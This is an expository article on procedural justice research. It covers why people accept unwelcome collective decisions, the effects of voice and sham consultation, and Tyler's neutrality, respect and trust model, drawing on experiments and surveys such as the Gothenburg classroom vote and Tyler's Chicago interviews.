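# Procedural justice and why people accept collective decisions they dislike

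## What is procedural justice, and what does it claim about unwelcome decisions?

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the way people or institutions make a decision, while distributive justice is the perceived fairness of what they decide. Procedural justice theory is a body of social psychology that grew out of courtroom studies in the 1970s. It holds that people go along with an unwelcome decision more readily when they judge the process fair, especially when they had a say and were treated neutrally and respectfully. Researchers have since applied the idea to policing, taxation, workplaces and government. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field by MacCoun (2005), reports that one psychology database held almost 700 articles with "procedural justice" in their abstracts by early 2005.

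The word "justice" can mislead here because the psychologists measure whether people think a procedure is fair. A rigged process scores high on their scales if everyone believes it is fair. Philosophers and lawyers often use the word for a standard that a procedure meets or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

### A class decides what to do with its money

In the spring of 2009, two experimenters visited 12 high school classes in Gothenburg, Sweden, and offered each class about 15 dollars per student. Each class had to choose one use for the whole sum, either giving it to charity or keeping it to spend as they liked. *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) reports the experiment, which assigned the method of decision at random. In six classes, the students decided by majority vote in a secret ballot; in the other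 six, the teacher decided. Half the classes under each method discussed the question first, usually for about 20 minutes. Five of the six voting classes gave the money to charity, as did four of the six teachers.

Suppose a student wanted her class to keep the money, but the class gave it to charity. In this literature she is a "loser", which means only that the group did not choose the option she preferred. The decision has low outcome favourability for her because it does not match what she wanted, whatever her motive. Some of the Gothenburg students pointed out that the money could let classmates from poorer homes join school trips. A student who wanted to keep it for that reason would be as much a loser as one who wanted a party. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a congestion tax, whose opponents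 may object on behalf of poor people who have no alternative to driving.

An unfavourable outcome is also different from an unfair one. The student may regret the donation and still think it entirely fair. Her view of whether it is fair is a judgement of distributive justice.

The objective procedure is the way the class actually reached its decision, here the ballot or the teacher's ruling, and an experimenter or a school can change it. Perceived procedural fairness is a student's own rating of that procedure. The Gothenburg students answered the question "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Two students under the same procedure can give different answers.

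Decision acceptance is a person's willingness to go along with a particular decision. Compliance is acting as the decision requires, which people may do without accepting it, for many reasons, including fear of punishment. Perceived legitimacy is broader than either. It is the belief that an authority, such as a teacher or a majority, is entitled to make such decisions at all. A person can hold that belief and still resent a decision, or accept a decision she likes from an authority she thinks has no right to make it.

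### Why evidence about one reaction does not settle another

Researchers do not use these labels consistently, so the wording of a survey question is a safer guide to what it measures than the name researchers gave it. Persson and colleagues report the answers to their fairness question as "perceived legitimacy". Four years later Esaiasson and colleagues, a team that included all three of the earlier authors, asked the same question and called the answers "perceived procedural fairness", which is the plainer description. Their acceptance question, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?", combines acceptance with compliance and records what people say they would do.

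Whether the fairness of a procedure or of its outcome appears to matter more can depend on which attitudes a study measures. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 employees of an American manufacturing plant about their latest raise. They calculated how much of the variation in employees' attitudes each kind of fairness explained beyond what the other explained. Distributive justice, the fairness of the raise itself, explained more of the employees' satisfaction with their pay. Procedural justice explained more of their trust in the supervisor and their commitment to the company. A survey of one plant cannot establish causation, but studies of courts and politics have found the same split.

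Research on obeying the law has a similar gap. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) listed in the bibliography *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018) treated procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance as separate variables and gathered 95 samples of people. Only 50 samples allowed a comparison of all three variables, and another 42 gave a correlation for only one pair of variables.

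Some of the evidence concerns what people did. In American court-annexed arbitration, a litigant who dislikes the arbitrator's award can reject it and insist on a trial. MacCoun describes an analysis of such cases from federal courts in nine states, in which accepting the award was more strongly associated with the litigants' fairness ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the litigants had money at stake. But they could reject the decision, which a taxpayer or the student whose class has given the money away cannot do.

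### From the courtroom to the group

Before the 1970s, psychologists who studied fairness focused on outcomes. Their leading account was equity theory, which Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, summarise as a comparison of ratios. A worker divides what she gets by what she puts in, does the same for a colleague, and feels unfairly treated if her own ratio is lower. The calculation does not include how the pay was set.

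The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker added the missing part. They asked who holds control at each stage of a dispute. Process control is control over the presentation of evidence and argument. Decision control is control over the result. The familiar ways of settling a dispute differ in how they distribute the two:

| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
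|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties, who give up some of it to a mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial, idealised | The parties | A third party |
| Autocratic inquiry, idealised | A third party | A third party |

MacCoun recounts studies in which Thibaut and Walker had American students imagine various conflicts and rate ways of resolving them. The descriptions avoided words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that students would not just pick the system they knew. A strong majority considered the adversarial arrangement the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial, though people in Asian countries tended to be split between adversarial hearings and mediation.

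*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes another experiment, in which the students were the defendants. The 111 male undergraduates believed they were charged with wrongdoing they knew they had not committed. The experimenters tried each case by an adversary or a nonadversary procedure, then told the student he had been found innocent or guilty. This design separates the effect of the procedure from that of the verdict, since some students lost under the procedure that people generally consider fairer and others won under the one they consider less fair.

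*Procedural Justice*, a history of the concept by Bobocel and Gosse (2015), reports that across Thibaut and Walker's whole research programme, disputants preferred procedures that let them present their case, and thought them fairer, even when someone else controlled the verdict. Thibaut and Walker still explained this in terms of outcomes, arguing that people want to present evidence because it gives them indirect influence over the result. In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger renamed process control "voice", and two years later he and his colleagues coined "fair process effect" for the extra satisfaction that comes from having voice. The term now usually covers any tendency to react better to a decision when its process seems fair.

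Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who worked on how groups share out resources, approached the subject from another side. In 1980 he proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure:

- Consistency: the same treatment for different people and at different times.
- Bias suppression: no room for the decision maker's self-interest or fixed preconceptions.
- Accuracy: decisions that rest on good information and informed opinion.
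- Correctability: a way to change or reverse a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: attention to the concerns of everyone the decision affects.
- Ethicality: agreement with the moral standards of the people concerned.

Leventhal's list was largely speculation, as Bobocel and Gosse note, although later studies supported it. He expected people to weigh the rules differently in different settings, and the rules can conflict. For example, a judge who fits each sentence to the offender may decide more accurately but less consistently. In Gothenburg, the teachers' extra information about the two options favoured them on accuracy, while the ballot did better on representativeness.

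Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, noted that this list has little in common with Thibaut and Walker's scheme. Representation is the only shared item, and Leventhal left it unclear whether he meant a chance to speak, a share in the decision, or both. That ambiguity is serious for collective decisions. A public hearing offers only process control, whereas a vote that counts gives each person a small piece of decision control, so evidence about the effect of hearings does not automatically apply to votes.

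In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler argued that self-interest could not account for all the findings. They proposed that people also read a procedure as a sign of their standing in the group, so they value a fair hearing even when it gains them nothing. They thought both motives probably operate together. They expected procedure to matter most for people's lasting attitudes to a group and its leaders, whereas satisfaction with a single decision would depend more on the outcome. Popular accounts of the theory tend to omit this distinction, but the pay-raise survey supported it a year later.

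### The chain from procedure to acceptance

All these versions share the same sequence, which Esaiasson and colleagues set out in three steps. An authority makes a decision by some objective procedure. The people affected judge how fair that procedure was. Their judgement then makes them more or less willing to accept the decision. Reforming the procedure can raise acceptance in this way only if people notice the reform, think it makes the procedure fairer, and let that judgement affect their willingness to accept the decision.

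Because the steps come in sequence, their effects multiply, and the product of two moderate effects is small. In one of the team's experiments, adults recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station read about a ban on religious symbols in local schools, decided either by referendum or by expert administrators. All measures ran from 0 to 1. Using a referendum instead of experts raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale was associated with a 0.378 rise in acceptance. Multiplying these gives an effect of the referendum on acceptance, through perceived fairness, of about 0.108, or roughly two thirds of a point on the original seven-point scale.

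The estimate of how the procedure affects perceived fairness is more reliable than the estimate of how perceived fairness affects acceptance. The experimenters assigned the procedure at random, so the difference in perceived fairness is its effect. They could not randomly assign how fair people felt the procedure was, so other factors may explain the link between fairness and acceptance. People who already like a decision, or who trust authorities in general, may report more of both, and statistical controls remove only part of that bias.

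Outcome favourability also affects acceptance in two ways. People more readily accept decisions they wanted anyway, and they also tend to rate the same procedure as less fair when they lose than when they win. Some of the apparent effect of the process on acceptance can therefore be an effect of the outcome.

Few studies have tested the whole sequence. Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 journal articles on the theory in 2009 and found that 52 had experimentally varied the objective procedure. Three of those measured acceptance of a decision. The rest of the 500 were observational and examined only the relation between feeling fairly treated and reacting well. That relation is well documented, but a government choosing a procedure needs to know what happens when the procedure changes.

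### One person's case and everyone's rule

Most of the classic research is about one authority making a decision about one person. Tyler, for example, interviewed 652 Chicago residents about a recent encounter with the police or the courts. Nearly half had called the police for help, 31 percent had been stopped by an officer and 23 percent had gone to court. In each case, an official could listen to the person, explain the decision and treat them politely or rudely.

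When a decision binds a whole population, officials have few occasions to deal with people individually, and no tax authority can give every taxpayer a hearing. Esaiasson and colleagues contrast the refusal of a building permit, where the state exercises authority over one applicant, with a tax rise, which affects everybody at once. Elected representatives, agency experts, judges or referendum voters make decisions of the second kind, and each arrangement combines qualities that laboratory studies vary one at a time. The stakes also differ, because a person who loses a vote on taxes or schools may object to what the decision does to other people, and treating her courteously does not answer that objection.

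*Realpolitik versus fair process* (Leung, Tong and Lind, 2007) reported three studies of decisions made at the level of the group. Whether people endorsed a decision depended more on how favourable the outcome was for the group than on procedural justice, the reverse of the usual result for decisions about individuals. Procedure mattered less to people who identified more strongly with the group. This is hard to reconcile with the account based on standing, which Lind also co-authored, because that account implies that the most committed members should care most about how their group treats them.

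## Why does being heard make people accept a decision, and when does it backfire?

Voice is the chance to express a view before or after a decision, whether or not the speaker has any power over the result. Experimenters have studied it more than any other feature of a procedure, but they still disagree about why it works.

Officials in New Jersey learned in the 1980s how much people want to be heard. They tried to relieve crowded civil courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration, with short, informal hearings. MacCoun, who took part in the evaluation, reports that eligible cases then took longer to finish. The officials had expected arbitration to replace trials, but few of these cases had reached trial before. Arbitration mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated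 telling their side of the story above winning the case or keeping costs down.

But a hearing can also change the award, so the litigants may have wanted to be heard, to win, or both, and their own account of their motives isn't enough to tell which. MacCoun cites work by Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) in which people choosing a procedure in advance looked for the one most likely to bring a good result. Once they knew the result, they judged the procedure by how well the authority had treated them.

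### Two explanations and a way to tell them apart

According to the instrumental explanation, people value voice because it may improve their outcome. Suppose a woman attends a hearing about a planned road, and stopping the road is worth *V* to her. She thinks her chance of stopping it is *p* if she stays silent and *q* if she speaks. On this view, speaking is worth only (*q* − *p*) × *V* to her.

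The non-instrumental explanation adds a value, *R*, that does not depend on the result, so voice is worth (*q* − *p*) × *V* + *R*. Part of *R* may come from being given a fair hearing, which Lind and Tyler saw as a sign of a person's standing. She may also want to say what she thinks, which researchers call a "value-expressive" motive.

Now suppose the officials invite her to speak after they have made a final decision. Nothing she says can change it, so *q* equals *p* and only *R* remains. If people care only about influence, they should react no better to speaking after the decision than to not speaking at all. If they care only about being asked, they should react as well as if they had spoken before the decision, at least if the late invitation seems equally sincere. If they care about both, their reactions should fall in between.

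A weakness of this test is that both *p* and *q* are beliefs, and a person who hears that a decision is final may still hope to reopen it.

### Speaking when nothing can change

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, ran the test with 179 students. The experimenter set each student a goal for how much of a work task to complete. The three-by-three design varied voice (none, after the decision or before it) and information (relevant to the task, irrelevant to it or none). That works out to about 20 students in each of the nine cells and about 60 in each voice condition.

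In the voice-before condition, the experimenter proposed a goal of 12, asked what the student thought, and then set the goal at 10. In the voice-after condition, as MacCoun describes it, the experimenter announced the goal, said it was final, and invited comments anyway. He listened and then calmly restated the goal. The remaining students had no chance to comment.

| Average rating | No voice | Voice after | Voice before |
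|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Acceptance of the goal | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.93 |

The results fell in the order expected if people care about both having influence and being asked for their views. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer to students, regardless of what chance they had to speak.

Voice before the decision raised perceived fairness by 1.27, from 2.43 to 3.70. Speaking after the decision, when nothing could change, raised it by 0.72, or about 57 percent of that gain. Speaking when something could change added the other 0.55. For acceptance of the goal, speaking after the decision produced 1.34 of the 1.60 gain, or 84 percent. This share is perhaps higher because students who already accept a goal have little room to accept it more.

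The 0.72 and the 0.55 each mix the value of being asked with the value of influence. Students who spoke after the decision reported feeling more control than students who did not speak, even though the experimenter had told them they had none. When Lind, Kanfer and Earley adjusted for this feeling statistically, it explained only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness. The remainder is the evidence that being asked matters in itself. It may be somewhat too large, because a few survey questions measure a feeling of control imperfectly, and the remainder includes whatever they miss.

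The extra 0.55 is hard to interpret for a different reason: students who spoke before the decision then saw the goal drop from 12 to 10, while no one else saw a goal change. The 0.55 could reflect the chance to influence the decision, seeing that they had influenced it, or relief at an easier task. Being invited to speak earlier may also have seemed more respectful.

To separate these, the experiment would have needed a group who spoke while the goal could still be changed and then failed to change it. Most people who lose in a public consultation are in that position, because they were told their views could matter and then the decision went against them. The students who spoke too late are the closest match, but the experimenter had not led them to hope they could change the goal.

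### What voice does to expectations

In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) measured those hopes directly. They gave 129 students five minutes to list unusual uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenters told the others that participants normally did this but their group would skip it, and had them write about their home towns instead. Before announcing the winners, the experimenters asked all the students about their chances of winning.

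Students who could argue their case expected to do better than those who could not, by about six tenths of a standard deviation. Half of the students would win regardless of what anyone wrote, so the chance to argue could not improve everyone's odds. Each student seems to have treated it as a personal advantage and overlooked that rivals had it too.

This partly supports the instrumental explanation, because people do believe that speaking will help them get what they want. But in this first study, students who expected to win rated the procedure hardly any fairer than students who expected to lose (a correlation of 0.035). From this study and a second one, Hildreth and colleagues concluded that higher expectations explained only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness. Higher expectations can also make a consultation backfire, because if every participant's hopes rise while the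 number of winners stays the same, the outcome falls further short of what the losers hoped for.

Economists reached a similar division using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In *How does voice matter?*, Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin used the game to separate four ways in which voice might work: the knowledge it gives, the satisfaction of expressing a view, the expectations it creates and the perceived fairness of the procedure. They found that self-expression and expectations had strong effects.

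How much each of the two motives matters seems to depend on the situation. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (Barry and Shapiro, 2000) reports two laboratory studies in which non-instrumental reasons for voicing a grievance mattered more when people had little prospect of influence. For example, someone who cannot change a decision may still want her objection on record.

How much people value being asked also depends on whether they think an authority owes them a say. Someone who thinks leaders have no duty to consult her will not feel snubbed when they don't. Platow, Huo and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identification Predicts Desires and Expectations for Voice*, found that people who identify more strongly with a group both want and expect more of a say in it. MacCoun reports that voice has stronger effects on people who dislike large differences in power, an attitude more common in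 the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico.

Many experiments probably overstate what a government could gain by letting people speak, because they compare voice with an explicit refusal of it, as the cardboard-box contest did. According to MacCoun, the psychologist Kees van den Bos found weaker effects when people had no opportunity to speak and nobody drew attention to it. Part of the measured benefit of voice therefore comes from people reacting badly to being openly refused it. A council that has never consulted anyone about its parking rules might gain less by starting than these experiments suggest.

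Asking people for their views can change what they do outside the laboratory. A major European political party asked a random subset of its supporters how important they considered various topics. In *Voice and Political Engagement*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021) found that supporters with more opportunities to give their opinions became more active in the party's campaign, as measured by its smartphone app. But these people already backed the party and had no unwelcome decision to accept, and increasing supporters' commitment is easier than reconciling opponents.

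### When speaking makes losing worse

Robert Folger, who coined the term "voice", also showed that it could backfire. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues (1979) combined the chance to speak with information about what other participants thought of how the rewards had been divided. When people learned that their peers also considered the result unfair, those who had spoken could react worse than those who had not. Psychologists call this the frustration effect, the reverse of the fair process effect.

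Folger's later work on resentment, which MacCoun summarises, suggests why being heard can backfire. People resent an outcome most when the authority has justified it poorly and they can easily imagine a better one. Someone who has just argued for a particular alternative can easily imagine it.

Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, gives another reason why being heard can backfire. In her example, Jane can make a decision that benefits her but harms a man. If she never hears from him, he can suppose that she did not realise it would harm him, but if he has pleaded with her first, he knows that she understood and went ahead.

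Theiss-Morse and her fellow political scientist John Hibbing tested this in an experiment with a self-interested decision maker. Participants who had been able to say what they wanted were much more upset about both the procedure and the outcome than those who had not. Theiss-Morse reports the direction of the effect but gives no figures, so its size cannot be compared with the gains that Lind, Kanfer and Earley measured.

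The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether voice without power helps, and the motives of the authority may explain why. The students had no reason to think that the experimenter who set their goals was profiting at their expense. The same is usually true of judges, and Theiss-Morse points out that much of the evidence for voice comes from courts. In an Illinois traffic and misdemeanour court, for instance, people who believed they had been able to argue their case more readily accepted decisions against them. Politics is different because most people think that members of Congress serve themselves most of the time. In one of Barry and Shapiro's studies, people's aims in speaking varied with the motives they attributed to the authority, which is compatible with this explanation.

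Even with a disinterested authority, some people get much less from a public meeting than others do. Theiss-Morse draws on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's study of town meetings in a New England town she called Selby, where every resident could speak. A retired businessman told Mansbridge that eloquent speakers could make others feel inferior and silence them. A farmer estimated that 40 percent of the people on his road stayed away, and thought that many of them felt inferior. Mansbridge concluded that such meetings could leave people feeling humiliated and more powerless than before, which makes the *R* in the earlier formula negative for them.

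### Voice without influence in politics

Survey researchers distinguish the belief that officials listen from the belief that they act on what they hear. In *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008), the political scientist Stacy Ulbig found that neither trust in government nor satisfaction with its policies rose when people felt they had a voice but no influence. In *Voice is Sometimes Enough* (2009), she studied 723 Americans who had contacted a public official, received a response and could say whether it satisfied them. She classified them by voice, the belief that officials would pay at least some attention to a complaint from them, and influence, the belief that people like them had at least some influence over government decisions.

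| What the person believed | Share of people | Effect on satisfaction | Chance of being satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither voice nor influence | 12.7% | baseline | 50% |
| Voice only | 22.0% | 0.265 | 60% |
| Influence only | 15.3% | 0.992 | 84% |
| Both | 49.9% | 1.355 | 91% |

The effects are coefficients from a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no answers. The last column converts them into probabilities for a person who, without voice or influence, would have a 50% chance of being satisfied. The estimate for voice alone is small enough that it could be due to chance, while both estimates that include influence are clearly positive.

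Ulbig then separated people whose official shared their race or ethnicity from people whose official did not. Compared with having neither voice nor influence, having voice alone had an estimated effect of about +0.43 in the first group and −0.64 in the second. The difference between them is statistically significant, but the negative estimate is not distinguishable from zero. Ulbig suggests that people trust an official who resembles them to share their concerns, so they would value that official's attention even if they had no influence.

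Ulbig writes that earlier political research shows voice without influence can be worse than no voice. Her 2009 data do not establish this. Only 126 people had contacted an official of a different race or ethnicity, and if the overall shares apply to them, fewer than 30 had voice without influence. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who got what they asked for may conclude that they have influence. The survey also does not describe what officials did with requests, so it cannot show whether people who believed they had influence were right.

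Surveys that combine beliefs about voice and influence can make voice look more powerful than it is. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) uses a 2025 survey of its member and candidate countries and calls political voice a key driver of trust in public institutions. But it examines how far people think they can influence government decisions, which corresponds to Ulbig's measure of influence. A government that responded by holding more hearings, without letting them affect its decisions, would be giving people a voice without the influence that the report links to trust.

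### Managers who ask and do not listen

Workplace researchers use the term "pseudo-voice" for cases where a manager asks for employees' views with no intention of considering them. Pseudo-voice requires pretence, unlike the voice-after condition of Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which the experimenter admitted that comments would change nothing. Employees cannot observe the manager's intention, so they have to infer it from signs such as timing and manner.

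*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which a leader let people give their opinions either before or after making a decision, and came across as either confident or unsure. Being heard after the decision produced more negative emotions and a greater willingness to withdraw than being heard before it, but only when the leader seemed confident. Perhaps people expect a confident leader to stick to a decision but think a hesitant one might still reconsider. If so, the participants were using the leader's manner to estimate their own influence. The experiments compared being heard late with being heard early, so they do not show whether asking too late is worse than never asking.

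Unfortunately, this suggests that a manager may be able to avoid resentment just by asking for people's views early and seeming undecided, even without having an open mind.

### Can a hearing pacify people under an unfair process?

The psychologist Ronald Cohen raised this objection in a 1985 article about employee participation. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer can offer limited participation to win loyalty while keeping control. MacCoun extended the worry to courts and governments. If people accept outcomes more readily after a courteous hearing, an authority can provide the hearing with little effort and leave a biased outcome unchanged. Such critics often speak of "false consciousness", originally a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a social system works against them.

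A colleague of MacCoun's watched a judge use a hearing in this way. Lawyers in a civil case had agreed on a settlement with no clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted a court to hear her. The judge put on his robe and staged a hearing for her in an otherwise empty courtroom, with the plaintiff on the witness stand. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a fellow researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjustors more formal, hoping that fewer clients would contest their claims.

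The settlement may have been a good one, and the plaintiff got the hearing she wanted. But the scene is troubling because her testimony did not affect the terms, which the lawyers had already worked out, and she may have thought that it did. MacCoun compares such cases to a practice the sociologist Erving Goffman described in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), in which con artists calm a victim, the "mark", so that he accepts his loss and goes home quietly. Goffman saw the same practice in ordinary institutions, which often console people with a new status, such as the title of vice president for a manager the company wants out of the way. This resembles the non-instrumental explanation of voice, in which a person gains standing even though the outcome stays the same.

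Tyler, whose research did much to establish the effects of voice, has answered that psychologists are describing how people react, without taking a position on whether people ought to defer to authorities. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not help a city council deciding whether to hold a consultation, because the council is choosing what to do with the findings.

A more substantial reply is that people resent sham consultation once they detect it, so an authority that wants lasting acceptance has to really listen. The frustration effect and the experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse both give this some support. But the reply works only if people can tell when their views have no effect and care about it.

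Whether people mind having no influence depends on why they have none. The students in the voice-after condition knew that their comments would change nothing and still rated the procedure fairer than students who had no voice. The experimenter was honest, so this was not a sham, but it does show that people can welcome a hearing that gives them no power. The participants in the Hibbing and Theiss-Morse experiment were angry at someone who heard them out and then served his or her own interests. People may therefore object more to visible selfishness than to their lack of influence. An official who ignores the public out of habit, or from sincere confidence in the plan, might not provoke the same anger.

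Detection is the harder condition to meet, because real authorities rarely disclose what participants in both experiments knew, either that the goal was final or that the decision maker stood to gain. A resident whose objection fails cannot easily tell whether officials considered and rejected it or never read it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley inferred that if voice seems fair even when the authority openly says it will not count, it should seem fairer still when the authority hides this.

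Officials sometimes make it obvious that they aren't listening. In a case MacCoun mentions, Los Angeles council members visibly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against his client, a strip club owner. An appeals court held that citizens had a right to courteous treatment, but a council could comply with such a ruling just by looking attentive.

Some people may also prefer not to notice that a procedure is a sham. MacCoun reviews research on "system justification", the tendency to see existing arrangements as legitimate even at one's own expense. In some of these studies, members of disadvantaged groups misremembered evidence in ways that made their position seem more legitimate, and readily accepted empty explanations. MacCoun doubts that this tendency explains the effects of fair procedures in general, partly because many of the strongest results come from disputes between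 two ordinary citizens, where the system is not at issue. Still, the research makes it less safe to assume that the people with the most to lose from a sham will be the first to recognize it.

A permanent minority can be consulted ten times and overruled ten times whether the procedure is honest or a sham, and its members can't tell which from the results alone. After enough losses, they may come to suspect even honest authorities. If most people already think politicians are self-serving, as Theiss-Morse argues, a council that consults in good faith may face the anger that a cynical one deserves.

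Sham consultation can backfire, as the reply says, but not reliably enough to keep authorities honest. Fairness ratings can't keep them honest either, because people may give high ratings to a convincing sham and low ratings to a sincere consultation that they distrust. MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it did. A researcher could keep the draft decision from before a consultation opened, trace which changes came from the submissions, and ask participants how much difference they think they made. This would show whether participants overestimate or underestimate their influence, without requiring the researcher to decide which outcome would have been just.

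## What do neutrality, respect and trust add to being heard?

Sixty-two percent of the Chicago residents whom Tyler interviewed about the police and the courts reported at least some opportunity to state their case. But the residents' fairness ratings depended more on how hard they thought the officer or judge had tried to be fair. The official's honesty, politeness and concern for their rights also mattered more than the chance to speak.

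In Lind and Tyler's explanation of voice, people value a hearing partly as a sign that they count. If so, other signs that they count should matter too. Their theory came to include three: neutrality, respect, and trust in the authority's motives.

### How treatment becomes a sign of standing

Lind and Tyler's group-value model (1988) is based on the assumption that people get a sense of self-worth from belonging to groups (Huo, Smith and colleagues, 1996). They therefore want to know where they stand in those groups, and they judge this by how the group's important representatives treat them. For example, a police officer represents the city, and a teacher represents the school.

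In 1992 Tyler and Lind extended the idea to explain why people obey authorities, in what became known as the relational model. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) describes three things people look for. Neutrality is the belief that a decision rests on a full and accurate assessment of the facts. Respect, which the paper calls "status recognition", is the feeling that the authority has shown a person the dignity due to a full member of the group. Trust is the belief that the authority is willing to consider the person's needs and is trying to decide fairly.

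Suppose a council rejects a woman's objection to a new road. If it was neutral, applying the same noise limits to her street as to every other, she has less reason to think it regards her neighbourhood as second-class. If the chair answered her questions politely, he showed respect by treating her views as worth answering. Trust depends on how she judges his motives, which are harder to see. They matter beyond this decision because an official who wanted to be fair this time will probably want to be fair next time. Neutrality, respect and trust do not always go together, and a brusque judge, for example, may be scrupulously neutral.

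Standing in the group then affects whether people accept a decision. Someone who feels secure in a group can see a loss as one of many decisions over a long membership, and she can defer to the group's authorities without feeling demeaned. She has less reason to go along if she takes the loss as proof that she is an outsider.

In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler treats voice and neutrality as parts of fair decision making, and trust and respect as parts of fair interpersonal treatment. A written rule can provide voice and neutrality even when officials cannot deal with people individually.

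### What mattered most in Chicago

Lind and colleagues report that Tyler first measured the three elements in a 1989 field study of reactions to legal authorities, and that all three correlated highly with perceived procedural fairness. In his 1988 analysis of the 652 Chicago interviews, Tyler used a longer list of criteria and estimated how strongly each one predicted perceived fairness with the others held constant.

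| What residents judged | Nearest element | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the authorities tried to be fair | Trust | 0.30 |
| Honesty | Neutrality | 0.23 |
| Politeness and concern for rights | Respect | 0.21 |
| Chance to speak and influence over the decision | Voice and decision control | 0.17 |
| Quality of the decision making | Neutrality | 0.17 |
| Knowing where to complain | None | 0.14 |
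| Lack of bias | Neutrality | 0.07 |
| Consistency with other experiences | Neutrality | 0.04 |

A weight of 0.30 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the first rating went with a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in perceived fairness. The weight for consistency is small enough to be due to chance. The matches in the middle column are approximate. In 1988 Tyler counted the effort to be fair as a form of impartiality, but the later model treated it as trust.

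Bias has a low weight partly because only 11 percent of the 652 residents reported any, and something so few people experienced cannot explain much of the variation among all of them. It may still have mattered a great deal to those who reported it.

Winners and losers also used different criteria. The effort to be fair had a weight of 0.32 among residents with an unfavourable outcome and 0.20 among those with a favourable one. Politeness and concern for rights showed the opposite pattern, with 0.15 for losers and 0.39 for winners. Tyler interpreted this to mean that people with bad outcomes looked past the official's behaviour to the motives behind it. That fits the experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in which a selfish decision maker made people angry. If people who lose collective decisions react in the same way, good manners will help less than evidence that the authority wanted to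 decide fairly.

The Chicago interviews were also the first wave of the panel study behind Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, so the book and the 1988 article are not independent evidence. According to Hamilton's review, *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. The 652 were those who had recently had substantial contact with the police or courts, and 291 people had such contact in the second wave. Tyler found that people's decisions to obey the law depended mainly on their personal morality and their belief that the law's demands were legitimate. The fairness of procedures was a crucial source of that legitimacy.

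Interviewing the same people twice lets researchers compare a person's view of the police before and after an encounter, which makes them less likely to mistake long-standing trust for an effect of the encounter. But this part of the study has the smallest sample, and Hamilton thought it most needed replication. Hamilton also warned that the book's causal models were theories, since other models might fit the data equally well.

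The review also questioned how far the theory extends. Tyler's book notes that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about unjust distribution, not unjust procedure. Hamilton suggested that when people are too short of a necessity such as potatoes, a government may no longer be able to gain time by letting them speak freely about the shortage.

### Does voice work through the other elements?

Lind and colleagues tested whether being heard matters because it makes an authority or opponent seem neutral, respectful and trustworthy. In their first study, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute and answered questions about it. The correlation between being heard and perceived fairness was 0.57, but it fell to 0.10 after adjustment for neutrality, respect and trust. In the second study, 345 American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary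 dispute, and the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.03.

The questions used to measure voice and trust overlap, which weakens the evidence from these numbers that voice has almost no effect of its own. In the first study, one of the two items for voice was "My views were considered and taken into account," and one of the two for trust was "What I wanted was considered in arriving at a solution." Most people would probably give similar answers to both, so adjusting for trust also removes part of the effect of voice.

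Folger and Konovsky found a similar overlap in their survey about pay raises. They grouped 26 statements about supervisors by how closely employees' answers correlated. Honesty, consistent standards, an interest in being fair and the chance to express one's side all fell into one group. Employees may form a single overall impression of a supervisor and base all these answers on it. If so, an authority can't learn from surveys which element to improve.

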